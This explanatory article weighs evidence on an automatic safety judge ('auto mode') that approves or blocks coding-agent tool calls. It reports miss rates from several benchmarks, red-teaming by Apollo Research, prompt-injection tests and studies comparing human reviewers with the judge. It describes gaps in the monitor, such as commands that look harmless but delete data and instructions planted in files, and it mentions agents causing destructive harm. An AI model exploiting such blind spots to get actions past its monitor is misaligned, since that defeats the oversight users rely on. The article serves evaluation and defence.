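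The dangerous actions in the two test sets probably differ in how obvious they are. Employees had noticed and objected to Anthropic's 52 actions, which suggests that many were fairly plain, while Ji and colleagues wrote every prompt to be ambiguous. Their 81% also includes edits that the judge never received, so their 70.3% is the fairer comparison with Anthropic's figure.

Neither percentage is an estimate for an ordinary working day. Developers write both vague and precise requests, and most requests don't lead the agent to attempt anything dangerous. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, a miss rate of 17% would let about two through, and a miss rate of 81% would let about eight through. A team that gives its agents vague instructions on shared systems has more reason to expect the higher miss rate.

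*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) defines danger differently, as a tool call that goes beyond what the user has previously authorised. The paper presents ConLeash, a system that checks for such calls. When the researchers replayed 50 sessions with 1,435 calls through auto mode, auto mode denied seven calls, six of them correctly, and missed most of the calls that went beyond the user's authorisation. For example, it allowed a deletion, which passed as a local file operation.

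The paper attributes the low recall to auto mode's purpose, which is to stop actions that are risky in themselves. The judge reads the user's messages, so the paper overstates its case when it claims that auto mode ignores what the user has agreed to. But consent usually matters only after a block rule has matched, so a call that matches no rule runs whether or not the user authorised it. Some of those calls may have been harmless, and the test doesn't show how much damage the others would have done.

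### Harm that isn't in the command

Some dangerous actions get through because nothing in the command or the conversation marks them as dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of tasks and counted how many ended in harm.

The first set, SABER, has 682 tasks that look like ordinary development work but can easily lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. The harm may come from an instruction planted in a file, a mistake by the agent, or a request that is dangerous given the state of the project. The second set, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a protected file.

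| Check | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

These figures differ from miss rates because the agent sometimes does nothing harmful even without a check. On SABER, auto mode was associated with about a quarter less harm than no check. On YoloFS-Ext, 64 tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 73 with no check, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also inexact because auto mode ran inside Claude Code, while the unchecked agent ran in a simpler program.

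In one task, the user asks for a database migration with the command `make migrate`, but the script behind it also deletes three tables. Auto mode understandably allowed the command, since the user had asked for exactly that. The Replit agent's `npm run db:push` posed a similar problem. A person reading a permission prompt would have seen the same harmless-looking text.

Caper, the researchers' own system, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to open, then gives a short report to a model judge. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. For the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script,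 made a backup and ran only the safe part.

To test whether this was just strictness, Wu and colleagues gave each dangerous YoloFS-Ext task a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, Caper's judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With it, the judge blocked 1.0% of them, while blocking the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Having the model predict the command's effects from the files cut harm about as much as observing them, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It needed the observed effects to tell safe tasks from dangerous ones.

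The benchmarks favour Caper somewhat. Its developers built YoloFS-Ext around the kind of hidden file damage that Caper can observe, and the improvement was smaller on SABER, which other researchers wrote. Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it runs commands without network access. In the Replit case, it would probably have reported an attempted connection to a database without showing what would happen to the data.

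Wu and colleagues also didn't test auto mode as Anthropic ships it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and GLM-5.3-Flash as the working agent. The choice of agent can affect harm more than the check does. With no check, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a gap of 33 percentage points. Caper, the most effective check on those tasks, reduced harm by 13 points.

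### Finding and fixing misses

Anthropic tried to reduce its judge's miss rate in a two-week exercise with Apollo Research. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test: failures of varying severity placed in real sessions, fixed benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, and live tests in which an agent attempts something harmful. Testers planted most of the dangerous actions in these tests.

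Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations for stopping them. After Anthropic changed the judge, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not received. According to Anthropic, the judge now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

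The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the judge to them. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for that set. If that rate also started at 12%, catching half of the earlier misses and missing 2% of the earlier catches would bring it to about 7.8%, so the overall figure doesn't seem to depend much on attacks that Anthropic had studied.

The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks or the false-positive rate after the changes. The improvement is hard to assess without the false-positive rate, because a judge can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. However, Anthropic's changes mainly gave the judge more information, which can reduce both missed attacks and false positives. The company warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

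Apollo Research also asks when a judge should step in, which affects how testers count misses. If an agent writes a harmful change into a file and publishes it an hour later, the judge could block either action. Blocking the edit is safer because waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the change, but it may interrupt work that would never have caused harm. A test that ends at the edit would record a miss even if the judge would have blocked the publication.

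### Prompt injections

For prompt injections, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and ran each ten times, which makes 720 attempts against each model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm to the user outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. Anthropic reports these results:

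| Agent | With the automatic check | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average, for its latest models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% (Auto-review) | 19.03% (Full Access) |

The right-hand column shows that the models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so auto mode had hardly anything left to stop. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160. The zero is good evidence that Claude with auto mode resists this set of attacks, but it provides very little evidence of how much auto mode contributes.

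Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 137 times in Full Access mode and 42 times (5.83%) with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. The two modes also differ in whether the sandbox is on, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The 5.83% doesn't apply to the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeating a scenario provides less evidence than trying a new attack. If the 72 scenarios are the real sample, the test rules out only success rates above about 4% for attacks of this type, compared with about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts. The attacks also originally targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This put all the tested models on a similar footing, but a real attacker could adapt an attack to the current model.

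Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection, built for the test, so the results don't reflect the protections in each company's own browser extension. The OpenAI model was more vulnerable in tasks that used the browser through screenshots.

Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect a user from malicious code in an outside package that the agent had been told to run. Wu and colleagues' results on hidden harm support that doubt. A researcher has since succeeded with an attack that was not in Trajectory Labs' test set.

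### Do people catch more?

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who has turned off permission checks, but arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how carefully people review actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. None of these commands ran. Anthropic then compared the answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. The remaining cells in the table are derived from the published counts.

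| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| **Total** | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Both allowed the same 110 commands, about one in ten. If a tester had reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

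The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, which may have made them less useful as a second check. Some dangerous commands may be hard for both people and auto mode to recognise.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with code that wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects might recognise the name of the company's live database, and they would have more to lose. This familiarity probably helps, but to match auto mode they would have to be more than six times as good as the testers. Tiredness explains little of the testers' poor result, since even early in a session they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

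Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measures average performance across people, not each person's reliability. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test a developer's main advantage over a judge, which is knowing what they meant by an unclear request. It therefore can't show whether developers or a judge would do better on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, where auto mode did badly.

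The announcement omits how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only nine, a judge that always missed the same one would also score 89%, and the large number of testers would make that figure look more certain than it is. The announcement also omits how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% on Anthropic's internal traffic suggests it didn't get its score this way, although the rate comes from a different test and an earlier version.

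An outside company recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic designed this comparison and published it to support a decision about its own product. Willison agreed with the broad conclusion that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode.

#### Evidence from real sessions

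Anthropic also looked at developers' real sessions on their own code. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A session counted against its permission mode if it contained an action the user hadn't explicitly requested that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database.

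Such an action occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This design avoids the unfamiliar code but has a different weakness, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of each kind, and six in each group contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish how often it flagged each kind of session, so a difference in flagging rates could explain the gap. For the two modes to be equally safe, the systems would have to flag auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often.

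Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, and people who tried it early may have been more skilled. They may also have followed Anthropic's advice to use it only in isolated environments, where less could go wrong. But auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, which gives each session more opportunities for harm. Anthropic gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

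Auto mode did better in both comparisons, and their main weaknesses are different. Together they make it likely that auto mode stops more of the plainly dangerous actions than a typical user clicking through prompts. Neither comparison looked separately at developers who read every command on a system they know well. Anthropic had originally said auto mode might be a step backwards for that group.
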